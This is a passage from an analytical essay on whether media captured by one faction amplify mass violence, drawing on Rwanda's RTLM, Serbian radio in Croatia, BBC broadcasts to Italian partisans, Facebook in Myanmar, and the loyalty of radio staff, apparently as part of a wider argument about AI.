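Prudence Bushnell, the State Department's second-ranking official for Africa, pressed her colleagues to jam the station. On an earlier trip, embassy staff had put her on the radio because fighting often died down when important foreigners were in town. She recalls in The Nation's *What the West Gets Wrong About the Rwandan Genocide* that a woman thanked her the next day and said no one had been killed that night.

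On 3 May the US Committee for Refugees, an advocacy group, publicly called for jamming. It argued that ending the broadcasts would also show extremist leaders that the outside world was serious about curbing them (quoted in Metzl, 1997, *Rwandan Genocide and the International Law of Radio Jamming*).

US officials could not be sure that RTLM was still broadcasting. Their monitors in Nairobi could pick up only shortwave, which RTLM apparently did not use. *Rwandan Radios* (Mann, 1994), an intelligence memorandum sent to the State Department on 3 May, cited a report that rebel shells had put the station out of action on 17 April. On 4 May, Assistant Secretary of State George Moose told a congressional subcommittee that the United States would probably have jammed RTLM if the rebels had not shelled it first. According to Reuters' *Rwanda radio calls for murder* (1994), Alison Des Forges of Human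 Rights Watch waited until Moose had left the room and then testified that RTLM was back on the air with weaker mobile transmitters. She had telephoned someone in Rwanda who was listening to it.

Moose's "probably" is hard to believe. On 5 May Frank Wisner, the Pentagon's third-ranking official, advised the White House that jamming would be "an ineffective and expensive mechanism" (The Independent, *America 'in touch with genocide suspect' as UN force left Rwanda*). Ferroggiaro (2001), who edited a collection of the declassified documents, notes that Wisner thought it wiser to help with relief. The State Department's lawyers also opposed jamming in early May.

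Senator Edward Kennedy raised the question of jamming again on 1 June. In his *Letter to The Honorable Warren Christopher, Secretary of State* (1994), he asked the government to make its jamming equipment available to the United Nations. He also wrote to the defence secretary, whose staff prepared an answer.

### Cost, danger and law

The answer, dated 9 June, is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Support for Humanitarian Efforts in Rwanda* (1994). Pentagon officials saw no effective way to jam RTLM from the ground outside Rwanda. The only suitable equipment was Commando Solo, a converted transport aircraft that cost about $8,500 an hour to fly. They wrote that it would have to jam the station 24 hours a day until the massacres ended, and that it was vulnerable to attack.

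At that price, a day of jamming would have cost $204,000. Sixty days, from Wisner's advice to the rebels' capture of Kigali on 4 July, would have cost about $12 million, or more if two aircraft had to overlap. In July the State Department was passing $19 million to the UN for relief. Jamming would therefore have been expensive, but not out of proportion to what the United States soon spent on the crisis.

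Wisner also thought that Rwanda's mountains would make jamming ineffective. But hills weakened RTLM's signal too, and an aircraft transmitting from above would have had fewer ridges blocking its signal. A better objection was the risk to a slow propeller aircraft circling over a war zone.

The legal objection to jamming came out of the Cold War. The Soviet Union began jamming American and British broadcasts in 1948 and had about a thousand jamming stations by 1949. The United States condemned the jamming, and an international telecommunications convention required members to avoid harmful interference with one another's radio services. Metzl doubts that a position developed against Soviet censorship should have protected a station that incited genocide. The Genocide Convention of 1948, which the United States had ratified, makes direct and public incitement to genocide a crime. But the Genocide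 Convention does not mention jamming, so the lawyers faced a conflict between two sets of obligations.

The UN Security Council could have removed most of the legal difficulty by authorising the operation under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to order enforcement measures. Pentagon officials noted on 9 June that the UN had no such mandate in Rwanda. Two weeks later the Council gave one to France, whose troops did not stop the broadcasts either. An adviser to the French president later said France had been willing but could not find the transmitter, a claim Human Rights Watch rejected.

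Metzl later proposed a permanent UN unit that could jam incitement. *U.N. Hate-Radio Jamming Would Send Wrong Signal*, published in the Los Angeles Times in 1997, asked who would choose the stations to jam and what would keep politics out of the choice. Richard Richter, director of the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, predicted that China would demand jamming of American programmes.

A case in Burundi, Rwanda's southern neighbour, shows that this worry was reasonable even when broadcasts were plainly hateful. In July 1995 Hutu extremists were running an anti-Tutsi station near the border with Zaire. Pentagon staff suggested that if local forces could not find and destroy it, the United States should help Burundi's government buy jamming equipment and train people to use it. Two months later the US ambassador judged that Burundi's Tutsi-led army was the main cause of deaths in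 the country. Jamming the station might have protected Tutsi civilians, but it would also have helped the side doing most of the killing.

### What jamming could have achieved

The estimate that RTLM accounts for a tenth of the participants in the violence implies that most of it would still have happened if the station had been silent from the start. By May, jamming could have prevented even less, because most of the killing was over. The estimate conflicts with Ferroggiaro's description of the broadcasts as "essential" to the extermination, which would mean that jamming might have stopped it.

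Suppose that a quarter of the participants had not yet joined on 5 May and that RTLM would draw in a tenth of that quarter. Perfect jamming would then have kept about 13,000 people out of the violence, and jamming that worked half the time about 6,000, at a cost of roughly $1,000 to $2,000 per person. The quarter is only a guess, but the calculation shows that jamming could have been worth its price without coming close to ending the genocide.

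According to Kennedy's letter, RTLM's announcers appealed for an end to the killing on one day in mid-May, apparently because the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights was about to visit. Human rights groups noticed a marked drop in civilian deaths. After he left, both the calls for murder and the killings resumed. If the appeal caused the lull, the announcers had great power over the killers. But leaders who wanted the commissioner to see a calm country could also have sent orders through officials and militias, so the appeal and the lull may have had the same cause.

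RTLM's announcers could sometimes save people. Metzl mentions a mechanic whose captors let him go after the station called for his release, and a journalist who telephoned repeatedly to beg for his life after a broadcast named him. The announcers retracted the accusation, and he survived. Commando Solo could have replaced RTLM's programmes with other messages on the same frequency instead of noise, but a foreign voice would not have had the authority that the announcers got from being close to the people who controlled the roadblocks.

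Rwandans already had one rival station, Radio Muhabura. Mann reported that it strongly criticised the killings and carried an appeal from President Clinton to end them. However, it belonged to the rebels, whom RTLM had taught its audience to fear. At a meeting on 26 April, American officials considered their own radio campaign to tell Rwandans how the massacres looked from outside. One official objected that none of the proposed measures would take the machetes out of the killers' hands.

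### Serbian radio in Croatian villages

A rival broadcast can make its hearers more hostile even when it is meant for someone else. From 1991 to 1995, Croatia fought a war of independence against its Serbian minority, whom Serbia supported. About 20,000 people died. More than a decade later, Serbia's public radio was still promoting Serbian nationalism to listeners at home, and its signal reached some Croatian villages near the border. Croats there could follow the broadcasts because Croats and Serbs understand each other about as easily as the British and Americans do.

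In *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012) first asked whether Croats listened to Serbian radio. In a street survey in places where an ordinary set could receive the signal, 87% of respondents knew they could get it. Where reception required a special amplifier, 56% said they had access. Of all those who could get Serbian radio, 78% listened at least occasionally and half listened several times a month. In the published version (2014), DellaVigna and colleagues conclude that non-political content was the main attraction. Some Croats tuned in for Yugoslav-era singers and heard political content as well.

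The researchers then compared villages with and without Serbian radio reception. They used an ordinary radio to test reception in 139 villages, and calculated signal strength from the terrain for 417 villages within 75 kilometres of the border. On both measures, villages with reception gave more votes to extreme Croatian nationalist parties in the 2007 parliamentary election. They were also more likely to have anti-Serbian graffiti in the village centre.

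The reception measured in a village was unrelated to its distance from the border, its exposure to the war or the size of its Serbian minority, so those factors are less likely to explain the vote. Reception of Hungarian radio, which few Croats could understand, had no effect on the vote, and neither did reception of two popular Croatian stations.

The persuasion rate was only 3% to 4%, but the extreme parties had few voters, and DellaVigna and colleagues attribute a substantial part of those parties' vote in the border region to Serbian radio. The moderate nationalists lost votes where people could hear it, and the Social Democrats gained votes in some versions of the analysis, so the broadcasts seem to have divided Croats from one another as well as from Serbs.

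A laboratory experiment tested whether the nationalism in the programmes mattered, or whether any Serbian voice would have reminded Croats of the war. Eighty Croatian students in Vukovar, a town near the border, were randomly assigned to hear Croatian radio alone, Croatian radio with Serbian public radio, or Croatian radio with B92, a private Serbian station that was more neutral towards Croats. Both groups that heard Serbian radio became more hostile to Serbs than the first group, but the increase was larger among those who heard public radio. Attitudes to Bosnians and Hungarians did not change.

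The experiment recorded what students said soon after listening, and its effect on their support for extreme parties was not statistically significant. The village study measures votes and graffiti rather than violence. Still, the results show how two captured media could make a conflict worse without cancelling each other out, because broadcasts that rally one side also give listeners across the border a reason to rally behind their own. This resembles the backfire in German towns with little history of antisemitism, except that Serbian broadcasters were not trying to influence Croatian listeners.

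### The BBC and the Italian resistance

The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) aimed its Italian service at people under enemy rule. After the Allies landed in southern Italy in 1943, German forces occupied the rest of the country with the support of Italians loyal to the fascist leader Mussolini. Partisans fought them until May 1945. The BBC broadcast in Italian for more than four hours a day. Its news bulletins often ended with apparently meaningless sentences, which told particular partisan groups about air drops, bombing raids or troop movements.

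Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues (2020), in *War of the Waves*, used sunspots to measure the effect of these broadcasts. The signal from Britain reached Italy by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer high in the atmosphere. Sunspot activity changes how well the ionosphere reflects radio waves, by an amount that depends on distance from the transmitter. Reception in an Italian town therefore varied from month to month for reasons unrelated to the war. The researchers used software to predict the signal in each municipality and month, then compared changes within each place over time, as in the German study.

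There is no record of resistance by town and month, so the researchers counted episodes in which German or fascist forces responded violently to partisans or civilian resisters. A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength raised the number of these episodes by almost three times the monthly average.

Several results suggest that this was a coordination effect:

- Only the current month's signal mattered. If the BBC had won people over, good reception in earlier months should have mattered too.
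- The effect was stronger shortly before the liberation of a nearby city, when partisan attacks were probably of most use to the Allies.
- It was weaker during Allied bombing of fixed targets, perhaps because the BBC's messages kept partisans away.
- Towns that had received the BBC well throughout the occupation did not vote differently in 1946, though this comparison is less reliable.

The BBC had an audience that trusted it. In a 1943 survey in newly liberated Sicily, 61% of respondents had listened to it, on average 18 times a month. Gagliarducci and colleagues suggest that organised brigades had already attracted most of the regime's active opponents, who needed tactical information more than encouragement.

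Counting reprisals measures resistance only indirectly. German commanders may have punished some towns more harshly because they believed people there were listening to London, even if the local partisans did nothing new. Because the study counts reprisals, its main result is also an increase in violence against Italians. By the definition used for RTLM, the BBC amplified the violence, although it was helping people fight an occupation. It may have reduced total deaths if the partisans helped end the war sooner, but the study does not measure that. A finding that broadcasts increased violence does not by itself justify silencing them.

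Italy's fascist government set aside 60 million lire for jamming stations in 1940, and from 1941 anyone caught listening to the BBC faced two months in prison and a fine. The jamming evidently did not work well enough to prevent the effect Gagliarducci and colleagues found.

### When rival stations offset each other

Mussolini's side also had its own radio. Gagliarducci and colleagues did not find that it reduced resistance where its signal was strong, as it should have if rival stations simply pulled listeners in opposite directions. They also found no effect on resistance from the Allied stations in liberated southern cities, which mainly broadcast propaganda. None of these stations helped anyone carry out an attack. A partisan who could not hear the BBC's coded sentence, however, might miss an air drop, and hostile opinions from another station could not replace or cancel that sentence.

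Rival broadcasts are more likely to offset each other when they address the same people about a choice those people have not yet made. Weimar radio's effect on the Nazi vote does not test this, because the Nazis had no stations of their own.

Cold War Germany comes closer to a test, since many East Germans could receive West German television as well as their own. Gagliarducci and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller, which found that western television increased support for East Germany's communist government, mostly because it was entertaining. Danning cites another study that found no link between access to western television and protests. Viewers used western television for their own purposes, much as Croats listened to Serbian radio for its music.

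The BBC's German broadcasts seem to have worked in combination with events, since reports that a war is going badly are easier to believe when bombs are falling. Gagliarducci and colleagues cite later research by Adena and colleagues, which found that Allied bombing made acts of disloyalty, such as working slowly, more likely, and that exposure to the BBC tended to strengthen this effect.

### A radio drama about two villages

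*Musekeweya* is a Rwandan radio soap opera about two fictional communities that come into conflict, with messages about reducing prejudice, preventing violence and recovering from trauma. Elizabeth Levy Paluck, a psychologist then at Harvard, tested it in a yearlong field experiment about a decade after the genocide. She randomly assigned some communities to listen to *Musekeweya* and others to listen to a soap opera about health. Both groups listened to a drama, so differences between them should come from what they heard and how they discussed it.

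In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Paluck separates personal beliefs, or what someone thinks is true or right, from perceived norms, or what he thinks other people do or accept. A man may disapprove of marriage between Hutus and Tutsis but notice that his neighbours no longer mind it, and so not object when his daughter chooses a Tutsi husband.

Paluck found that *Musekeweya*'s listeners perceived social norms differently from the health drama's audience, and behaved differently, on intermarriage, open dissent, trust, empathy, cooperation and healing from trauma. Their personal beliefs, however, changed little. Group discussion and emotion seem to have contributed to the drama's effects.

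The experimental result supports the idea that radio can change people's behaviour without changing their personal views. RTLM told listeners that their neighbours were joining the killing and that the authorities approved. *Musekeweya* may also have worked through listeners' beliefs about others, by suggesting that their neighbours would accept cooperation or dissent.

Paluck measured ordinary social behaviour in peacetime, so her experiment does not show that the drama would have prevented a killing. She assigned a small number of whole communities to the dramas, so differences between them could be due to chance. Listeners also knew what their government wanted to hear about ethnic relations, which might explain why some of them gave approved answers. But this does not easily explain a difference between the two groups, because the people who heard the health drama lived under the same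 government.

### Broadcasts asking rebels to come home

The case of the Lord's Resistance Army provides evidence about radio's effect on violence itself. This rebel group, led by Joseph Kony, began in northern Uganda in the 1980s and later moved through the forests of neighbouring countries. It abducted many of its fighters as children. Local FM stations broadcast messages urging fighters to leave, including appeals from relatives and from former fighters who had returned safely.

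The economists Alex Armand, Paul Atwell and Joseph Gomes studied these messages in *The Reach of Radio* (2020). They combined differences in coverage caused by terrain with changes over time in what the stations broadcast. This let them compare the same area before and after it received more defection messages. More messages led to more defections, fewer deaths, less violence against civilians and fewer clashes with security forces.

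For a fighter who already wanted to desert, the most useful part of such a message was probably that he could surrender without being killed or punished. RTLM similarly reassured people who were inclined to murder by promising that killers would go unpunished. Both used ordinary radio, so the difference in outcome came from what the sender wanted and what the audience was in a position to do.

Deserters had strong personal reasons to listen, and many had never chosen to join. The same messages might achieve much less with volunteers who believe in their cause and have families behind their own lines. Deserters also needed somewhere safe to go, which no broadcast could provide. A promise of safe surrender would soon stop working if soldiers shot the people who surrendered.

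### Peace on whose terms?

The defection messages also helped one side, because every fighter who left weakened the Lord's Resistance Army relative to its enemies. Few people would object to that, given what the group did to civilians. There is more reason to object when a government uses radio to promote national unity, since unity may include obedience to the people in power.

The winners of Rwanda's civil war led its government after July 1994. The government removed ethnicity from identity cards, restricted public talk of Hutus and Tutsis, and taught that colonial rulers had divided a single people. It also used laws against "divisionism" to punish critics. Radio carried its message of a shared Rwandan identity to the same areas that RTLM had reached.

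In *Erasing Ethnicity?* (2019), the economists Arthur Blouin and Sharun Mukand used differences in radio reception caused by Rwanda's hills to compare people with more and less exposure to these broadcasts. They ran experiments with villagers because people might have given only safe answers to a survey. Villagers with more exposure attached less importance to ethnicity, trusted members of the other group more and were more willing to meet them face to face. Blouin and Mukand conclude that attitudes had really changed. This goes further than Paluck's results, but her listeners heard only one drama, whereas the government broadcast for years with a near-monopoly of the air.

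This was a captured medium by the definition used for RTLM, yet it apparently reduced hostility between ordinary people, so capture does not always lead to more violence. The experiments measured relations between Hutu and Tutsi villagers but did not test whether either group could safely criticise the government. A villager who no longer thinks of his neighbour as a Tutsi may still be afraid to ask who killed his own relatives during the rebels' advance.

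## Whether three violent cases support a general rule

People who warn about AI cite the Reformation, Nazi Germany and RTLM because mass violence followed. They leave out Rwanda's post-war broadcasts, which are a counterexample to any rule that a captured medium makes a conflict more violent. Researchers call this selection on the outcome, because the cases are chosen by the result they are supposed to explain. Cases chosen this way can show that a captured medium may add to a massacre, but not how often this happens.

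### An invented example with 200 countries

Imagine 200 countries, each with a serious internal conflict. In 100 of them one faction has captured the main medium, and in the other 100 no faction has. Mass killing follows in five of the countries with a captured medium. A historian who studies those five finds incitement on the air every time and concludes that capture leads to mass killing. She has not looked at the countries without capture, where any of these could be true:

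| Mass killings in 100 countries with capture | Mass killings in 100 countries without capture | Mass killing with capture is |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | Half as common |
| 5 | 5 | Equally common |
| 5 | 1 | Five times as common |

Her five cases look the same in every row. Even in the last row, 95 of the 100 countries where one side captured the technology had no mass killing afterwards.

Studying only mass killings, even all of them, would not show whether capture raises the risk. Suppose factions had captured the medium in 160 of 200 countries, and the risk of mass killing was 5% everywhere. We would expect eight mass killings in countries with capture and two in the others. A historian who studied all ten would find capture in 80% of them, even though capture had no effect on the risk.

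A full count could still mislead her about causes. Suppose that only militias commit mass killings, and that they do so in a quarter of the countries that have them, regardless of who runs the radio. Suppose also that factions with militias can more easily seize a radio station, so militias exist in 20 of the countries with capture but only four of the others. There would then be five mass killings in countries with capture and one in the others, as in the last row of the table, even though the broadcasts caused none of them.

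This criticism does not affect Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate for RTLM, because he compared villages within Rwanda, and that comparison does not depend on why anyone chose to study the country. But the estimate comes from a country where a genocide took place, so it cannot give the risk that a captured station elsewhere will contribute to one. The other two precedents add little here, since neither side captured the Empire's presses and the research on Germany measured votes and persecution rather than deaths.

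### Partisan media without mass killing

For much of the nineteenth century, most American newspapers openly supported a political party. Parties rewarded friendly editors with government printing contracts and jobs in the post office. As late as 1870, only about one in nine big-city dailies was independent, according to the economists Matthew Gentzkow, Edward Glaeser and Claudia Goldin. Election riots sometimes killed people, but in most of the country, readers of rival parties' papers did not massacre one another.

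The American Civil War of 1861–65, in which more than 600,000 soldiers died, is an obvious problem for this example. Southern states had suppressed antislavery newspapers and mail since the 1830s, so one side had partly captured the press there. But the war was about slavery, and it is hard to say how much the newspapers added to a conflict that deep.

The party press also contributed to at least one later massacre. In 1898 the *News and Observer* of Raleigh, North Carolina, campaigned for the Democrats with months of stories and cartoons about the supposed danger of black people holding office. That November, armed white supremacists in Wilmington killed at least 14 black residents, and probably many more. They burned the office of the city's black newspaper and forced the elected local government to resign. Strongly partisan papers were common across the United States, but few cities also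 had an armed movement ready to overthrow the local government.

Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, reached tens of millions of Americans by radio in the 1930s. He turned against President Franklin Roosevelt and later broadcast antisemitism and sympathy for fascism. In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, the economist Tianyi Wang (2021) compared counties where terrain made reception better or worse. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered Roosevelt's 1936 vote share by about two percentage points. Places with more exposure were also more likely to have a branch of the German American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, and bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War.

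Coughlin therefore seems to have persuaded people, and some of his followers beat up Jews in New York and Boston, but no mass killing followed. He bought airtime on stations he did not own, and most of them dropped him after the broadcasters' association restricted such sales in 1939. In January 1940 the FBI arrested 17 men linked to the Christian Front, a movement he had inspired, on charges of plotting to overthrow the government. The jury convicted none of them, but the arrests showed that the federal authorities were not on the movement's side.

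Neither American example is a good test of capture, because the parties had rival newspapers and Coughlin never controlled the stations. East Germany is a better test, because its Communist rulers controlled all domestic broadcasting for four decades. Their guards shot people at the border, but there was no mass killing. Many other one-party states have had similar control without mass killing. But some of them would not belong in the invented table, because a government that has already crushed its opponents may have no open conflict to make worse.

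### Radios and phones across countries

Research on radio and phone ownership comes closer to a real count. In *Explosive connections?*, Warren (2015) used surveys of 286,299 households in 24 African states, including Rwanda, from 2005 to 2010 to estimate the shares of households with a radio and with a mobile phone at each point on the map. He then compared places where deadly violence had occurred with 10,000 randomly chosen points, making the comparison within countries and adjusting for wealth, electricity, population density, towns and earlier violence.

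Warren found less violence where more households had radios, and more violence where more had phones. Ten percentage points more radio ownership went with about 41% fewer expected violent events per square kilometre, and ten points more phone ownership went with about 26% more. These percentages come from coefficients of −5.26 for radio and 2.33 for phones, which apply to the logarithm of the expected number of events. In a version of the model that let the effect of phones depend on radio ownership, ten more points of phone ownership went with nearly twice as much violence where nobody had a radio, but only 12% more where 80% of households had one.

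Warren explains the difference by the kind of audience each technology reaches. A radio station addresses everyone within range, which makes it useful to a government appealing for national unity. People mostly phone others like themselves, so phones suit appeals to one group against another. His earlier comparison of countries, *Not by the Sword Alone* (2014), examined mass media as a source of state strength. Blumenau, Kim and Romney, in *Not by the Pen Alone*, summarise Warren's 2014 result as showing that denser media create substantial barriers to armed challenges to the state.

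If Warren is right, a radio station under government control will often make a country calmer, contrary to the third premise of the argument from precedent. But he measured who owned a radio, not what the stations broadcast or who controlled them. He also counted violent events rather than deaths, so a massacre of hundreds could count the same as an attack that killed one soldier. His figures could therefore show less violence where a medium prevented many skirmishes but helped people organise a genocide.

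The study also does not use accidents of terrain to separate radio's effect from other differences between places. Fighting may destroy radios or drive away their owners. Warren checked for this in Uganda, where he had surveys from 2006 and 2011, and found no sign that ownership had changed differently in violent areas, but his estimates were too imprecise to detect a moderate effect.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided Africa into squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres and found that those with a mobile phone signal in 2007 were more likely to have deadly organised violence in 2008. They argue that phones help rebel leaders coordinate distant units and monitor their own fighters.

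*Mobile phone coverage and violent conflict*, a later study of 32 African countries from 2008 to 2018, found that coverage raised the probability of a conflict event in a grid square the following month by 0.28 percentage points. This is a large increase relative to the average monthly probability, which was only 0.39%.

In *Is the Phone Mightier than the Sword?* (2015), Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found the opposite in Iraq. They compared districts, and the areas around individual phone towers, as the network grew from 2004 to 2009. Insurgent attacks on government and Coalition troops fell where coverage expanded. A likely reason is that phones let civilians report insurgents without being seen. But insurgents also found phones useful. According to a news report cited by Pierskalla and Hollenbach, they attacked water and electricity supplies but spared the phone network.

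Warren suggests that phones had different effects in Iraq and Africa because nearly all Iraqis already had access to mass media. The difference could also be due to Iraq having a large foreign army that could act quickly on a tip, while a villager in eastern Congo might have had nobody to call. Bailard (2015) compared 599 ethnic groups in 121 countries to test whether phones gave groups more reason to fight or made it easier for them to organise, and found only mixed support for either explanation.

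No faction controls what people say to one another by phone, so if the African results are right, a communication technology can increase violence without being captured by one side.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook had more influence than a phone company over what its users saw, but it belonged to no side in Myanmar's conflicts. The American company made money by keeping people's attention, and its software promoted posts that users were likely to react to. It spread very quickly in Myanmar. Before 2013, a SIM card there cost as much as $2,000 (Bergren and Bailard, 2017, *Information and Communication Technology and Ethnic Conflict in Myanmar*). After two foreign phone companies began service in 2014, the price fell to $1.50, and most people who went online did so through Facebook's app.

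In August 2017, after insurgents from the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, attacked police posts in Rakhine State, the army killed thousands of Rohingya and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported a year later that the army had committed mass murder and rape, and that its top generals should be investigated for genocide. The mission also documented a campaign of hatred on Facebook and criticised the company's response as slow and ineffective. It did not claim to know how much violence the posts had caused, and called for an independent examination of that question.

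The army was one of many groups using Facebook. Coda Story, an online magazine, describes activists, political parties, ethnic armed groups and civilian officials fighting their conflicts there too. The army's Directorate of Public Relations and Psychological Warfare helped flood social media with pictures of dead Hindus and said Rohingya insurgents had massacred them. Hatred of the Rohingya also spread outside Facebook. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* lists calls for violence against them in officers' speeches, in Buddhist temples, on YouTube and in anonymous messages sent by Bluetooth to phones in cafés.

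In *When Facebook Is the Internet* (2024), the economist Tuuli Tähtinen tried to measure Facebook's effect by comparing places with and without mobile coverage. She found no link between access and the probability or intensity of conflict across the country, but she did find suggestive evidence that conflict was slightly more likely in places with access during the Rohingya crisis. The 2021 version of the paper reported that access reduced conflict on average, so the national result is not very stable. Bergren and Bailard found that the spread of phones was more often associated with less violence than with more violence by ethnic groups against the state, but that result doesn't cover the army's attacks on the Rohingya.

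Comparisons between places could easily miss Facebook's most important effects. Soldiers attacked Rohingya villages because their commanders sent them, whether or not the village had a signal. Facebook posts may have encouraged the generals to go ahead by making people in Yangon, Myanmar's largest city, more willing to accept the expulsion. That would have affected villages with and without a signal.

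The violence of 2012 shows that organised attacks on the Rohingya did not require a mass audience on Facebook. That year Buddhist mobs burned Rohingya villages, schools and mosques. Nearly 200 Rohingya died and about 140,000 people lost their homes. Nationalist monks already had followers online, but few people in Myanmar could afford a phone, so most could not have seen the monks' posts. The killing in 2017 was much worse. The spread of Facebook is one possible reason, and another is that the army led the attacks this time.

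The evidence that Facebook made the killing worse is still weak. If it did, then a medium can amplify violence without being controlled by one faction, because the army could reach a large audience through a platform that it did not own and that its opponents could also use. Either way, the case shows that stopping factions from owning a platform would not keep them from using it for incitement.

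The army later gained some control over the platform without owning it. Six weeks after seizing power in February 2021, it ordered phone companies to cut off mobile data. Fertig found in *Technology of liberation or control?* that daily Facebook posts fell by more than half and protests by about a quarter. Protests fell more where more people had been online, but violence showed no matching change. As the army arrested more people for what they posted, fewer posts dealt with politics, and more of the political ones used pro-military language. A faction can thus gain some control over a medium by making its opponents afraid to speak.

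### What the violent cases have in common

Four conditions recur in the violent cases. An armed organisation was ready to act, officials permitted or ordered the violence, part of the audience was already hostile to the victims, and the faction's opponents had little chance to answer.

The best-measured condition is an audience that is already hostile. Nazi radio increased persecution where antisemitism had a long history and reduced it where it had not. Research cited by Danning found that broadband internet increased racial hate crimes in the United States only in areas with more racism, and that campaigns against Indonesia's Chinese minority led to riots only where local conditions made them effective. These studies measured persecution, crime and riots, and none shows how much hatred must already exist before a medium can contribute to mass killing.

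RTLM's estimated effect was largest for militia violence, which is some measured evidence about armed organisations, but it does not show what the broadcasts would have done without militias. The stormtroopers in Germany, the army in Myanmar, the white supremacists in Wilmington and the weakness of the Christian Front also suggest that an armed organisation matters, but this is an inference from comparing the cases.

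The claim that official permission matters also rests mainly on such a reading. RTLM promised killers that nobody would punish them, Nazi leaders set off the pogroms of November 1938, and Myanmar's generals commanded the soldiers who attacked the Rohingya. Straus found that killing began later where moderate local officials resisted it. This is closer to a measurement, though it concerns timing rather than the effect of the broadcasts.

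The evidence that opponents must be shut out is the weakest. The Nazis had closed many rival newspapers by March 1933, and Hitler's speeches had won few votes while his rivals could still reply. But Rwandans could listen to the rebels' station during the genocide, and the army's critics in Myanmar could use Facebook in 2017. The effect of Serbian radio on Croatian villages also showed that having more voices on the air does not always help.

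The list has the same weakness as the three original precedents, because it comes mostly from places where people died. South Africa in the 1970s and 1980s met all four conditions to some degree. Its white government controlled broadcasting, banned the main black opposition movements and had powerful security forces, and many white voters feared black rule. The police killed hundreds of people during the uprising that began in Soweto in 1976, but the government never tried to exterminate the black majority, on whose labour the economy depended. By contrast, the leaders who took over Rwanda in April 1994 wanted the Tutsis dead. A faction's aims for a medium may matter more than any of the four conditions, and the studies of radio reception do not measure them.

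## Whether the medium obeyed: printers, broadcasters and their responsibility

Even a faction with murderous aims needs people to write its programmes, read them out and keep the transmitter running. A press or transmitter has no aims, so it cannot be loyal or disloyal. The premise that the medium served the faction faithfully is therefore a claim that printers, announcers, engineers and managers did what the faction wanted.

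### Why people served

Some propagandists published out of conviction and needed no orders. Julius Streicher founded *Der Stürmer* in 1923 and used it to spread hatred of Jews for more than twenty years. He kept publishing after the Nazi party removed him from his posts in 1940, following feuds with other leaders. Leipzig's printers, by contrast, worked mainly for profit, so Duke George had to ban Lutheran pamphlets to get them to print for his side.

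Hans Fritzsche is a better example of obedience. He became head of the government's radio news service in 1932, while Papen was chancellor. When the propaganda ministry absorbed the service in 1933, Fritzsche joined the Nazi party and moved to the ministry. He later ran the department that sent the ministry's instructions to newspapers, and then its radio division. He had once worked for a nationalist press company, so he may not have found it difficult to serve the new government.

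Fear is harder to document, because people who comply out of fear leave no record of what they would otherwise have done. The clearest case is the German radio staff who kept their jobs after August 1933, when the regime sent some of the best-known people in broadcasting to a concentration camp.

These motives affect how reliable people are. An official who obeys out of habit will probably obey the next government too, while a believer may go further than his leaders want. Fritzsche twice tried and failed to have *Der Stürmer* suppressed.

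### The radio purge of 1933

Hans Bredow, the senior official who had built up German broadcasting, resigned on the day Hitler became chancellor. That August the police arrested several of his former colleagues and took them to the Oranienburg camp, north of Berlin. They included Alfred Braun, a popular reporter; Kurt Magnus and Heinrich Giesecke, who had managed the national radio company; and Hans Flesch, who had lost his post as head of the Berlin station the year before, under Papen.

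A photograph shows the new prisoners lined up in front of the others at roll call. According to the picture agency Alamy's caption, the regime used bribery charges as a pretext and wanted to intimidate everyone else in radio. A caption is weak evidence of motive, but displaying famous men would have served that purpose.

Bredow wrote to Hitler asking him to free the men or let him share their fate. Hitler's government refused, and Bredow spent 16 months in custody awaiting trial, according to a student thesis by Suwelack. Less prominent people lost their jobs. The catalogue of the propaganda ministry's personnel files, Bundesarchiv's *Reichsrundfunkgesellschaft*, records that the ministry removed Friedrich Arenhövel as head of a station in 1934 because of his political past. It also lists the dismissal of two senior employees of the Berlin station but gives no reasons.

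The arrests came five months after the election of March 1933, so they cannot explain why the stations carried Hitler's campaign. Many of the engineers and announcers who put him on the air had worked for the Republic weeks earlier. Outsiders caused the best-known interruption. On 15 February, Communists in Stuttgart cut a cable with an axe, which ended the broadcast of a speech Hitler was giving there.

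Radio staff were used to broadcasting whatever the government sent them, and that habit was enough for one campaign. To keep stations compliant for longer, the regime had to replace and frighten staff. The effect of radio that Adena and colleagues measured in the March 1933 election therefore did not depend on the staff being convinced Nazis.

### Radio Rwanda and RTLM

Rwanda's hardliners lost control of Radio Rwanda before they founded another station. In March 1992, when Ferdinand Nahimana supervised Radio Rwanda, it repeatedly broadcast a false warning that Tutsis were about to attack Hutus in Bugesera, south of the capital. Hutus there then killed hundreds of Tutsis.

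A coalition government took office the following month, and its opposition parties insisted on a new direction for the station. According to Human Rights Watch, Nahimana lost his post, and Jean-Marie Vianney Higiro, a member of an opposition party, was later made director to make the station less partisan. By December 1993 Radio Rwanda had agreed to include the rebels in its broadcasts by political parties, but the genocide began before it did so.

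The station kept the same transmitters after these changes, but its new managers broadcast different things. The hardliners responded by setting up RTLM, with Nahimana among its founders. Losing Radio Rwanda delayed their broadcasts by about fifteen months but did not stop them.

In the first days after Habyarimana's death, RTLM called for killing while Radio Rwanda mostly played music. Radio Rwanda's staff were soon in danger. Tharcisse Rubwiriza was murdered at his home in Kigali on 8 or 9 April. He had presented a popular Sunday programme that reviewed the newspapers and discussed opposition views. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Journalists Killed in 1994* (1995) lists his work as the confirmed motive and a paramilitary group as the suspected killers. Higiro fled the country.

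The New Times' *Who are journalists killed during Genocide against the Tutsi* names 14 journalists killed in the genocide who worked for the state information office, which ran Radio Rwanda. One was Viateur Kalinda, a football commentator since 1978, according to allAfrica. The New Times reports that the killers targeted some journalists for their profession and others for who they were, so these deaths were not all punishments for refusing to cooperate. Whatever the motive, they would have frightened the survivors. Before the end of April, Radio Rwanda was broadcasting a speech the new president had given in Butare, telling people to get to "work".

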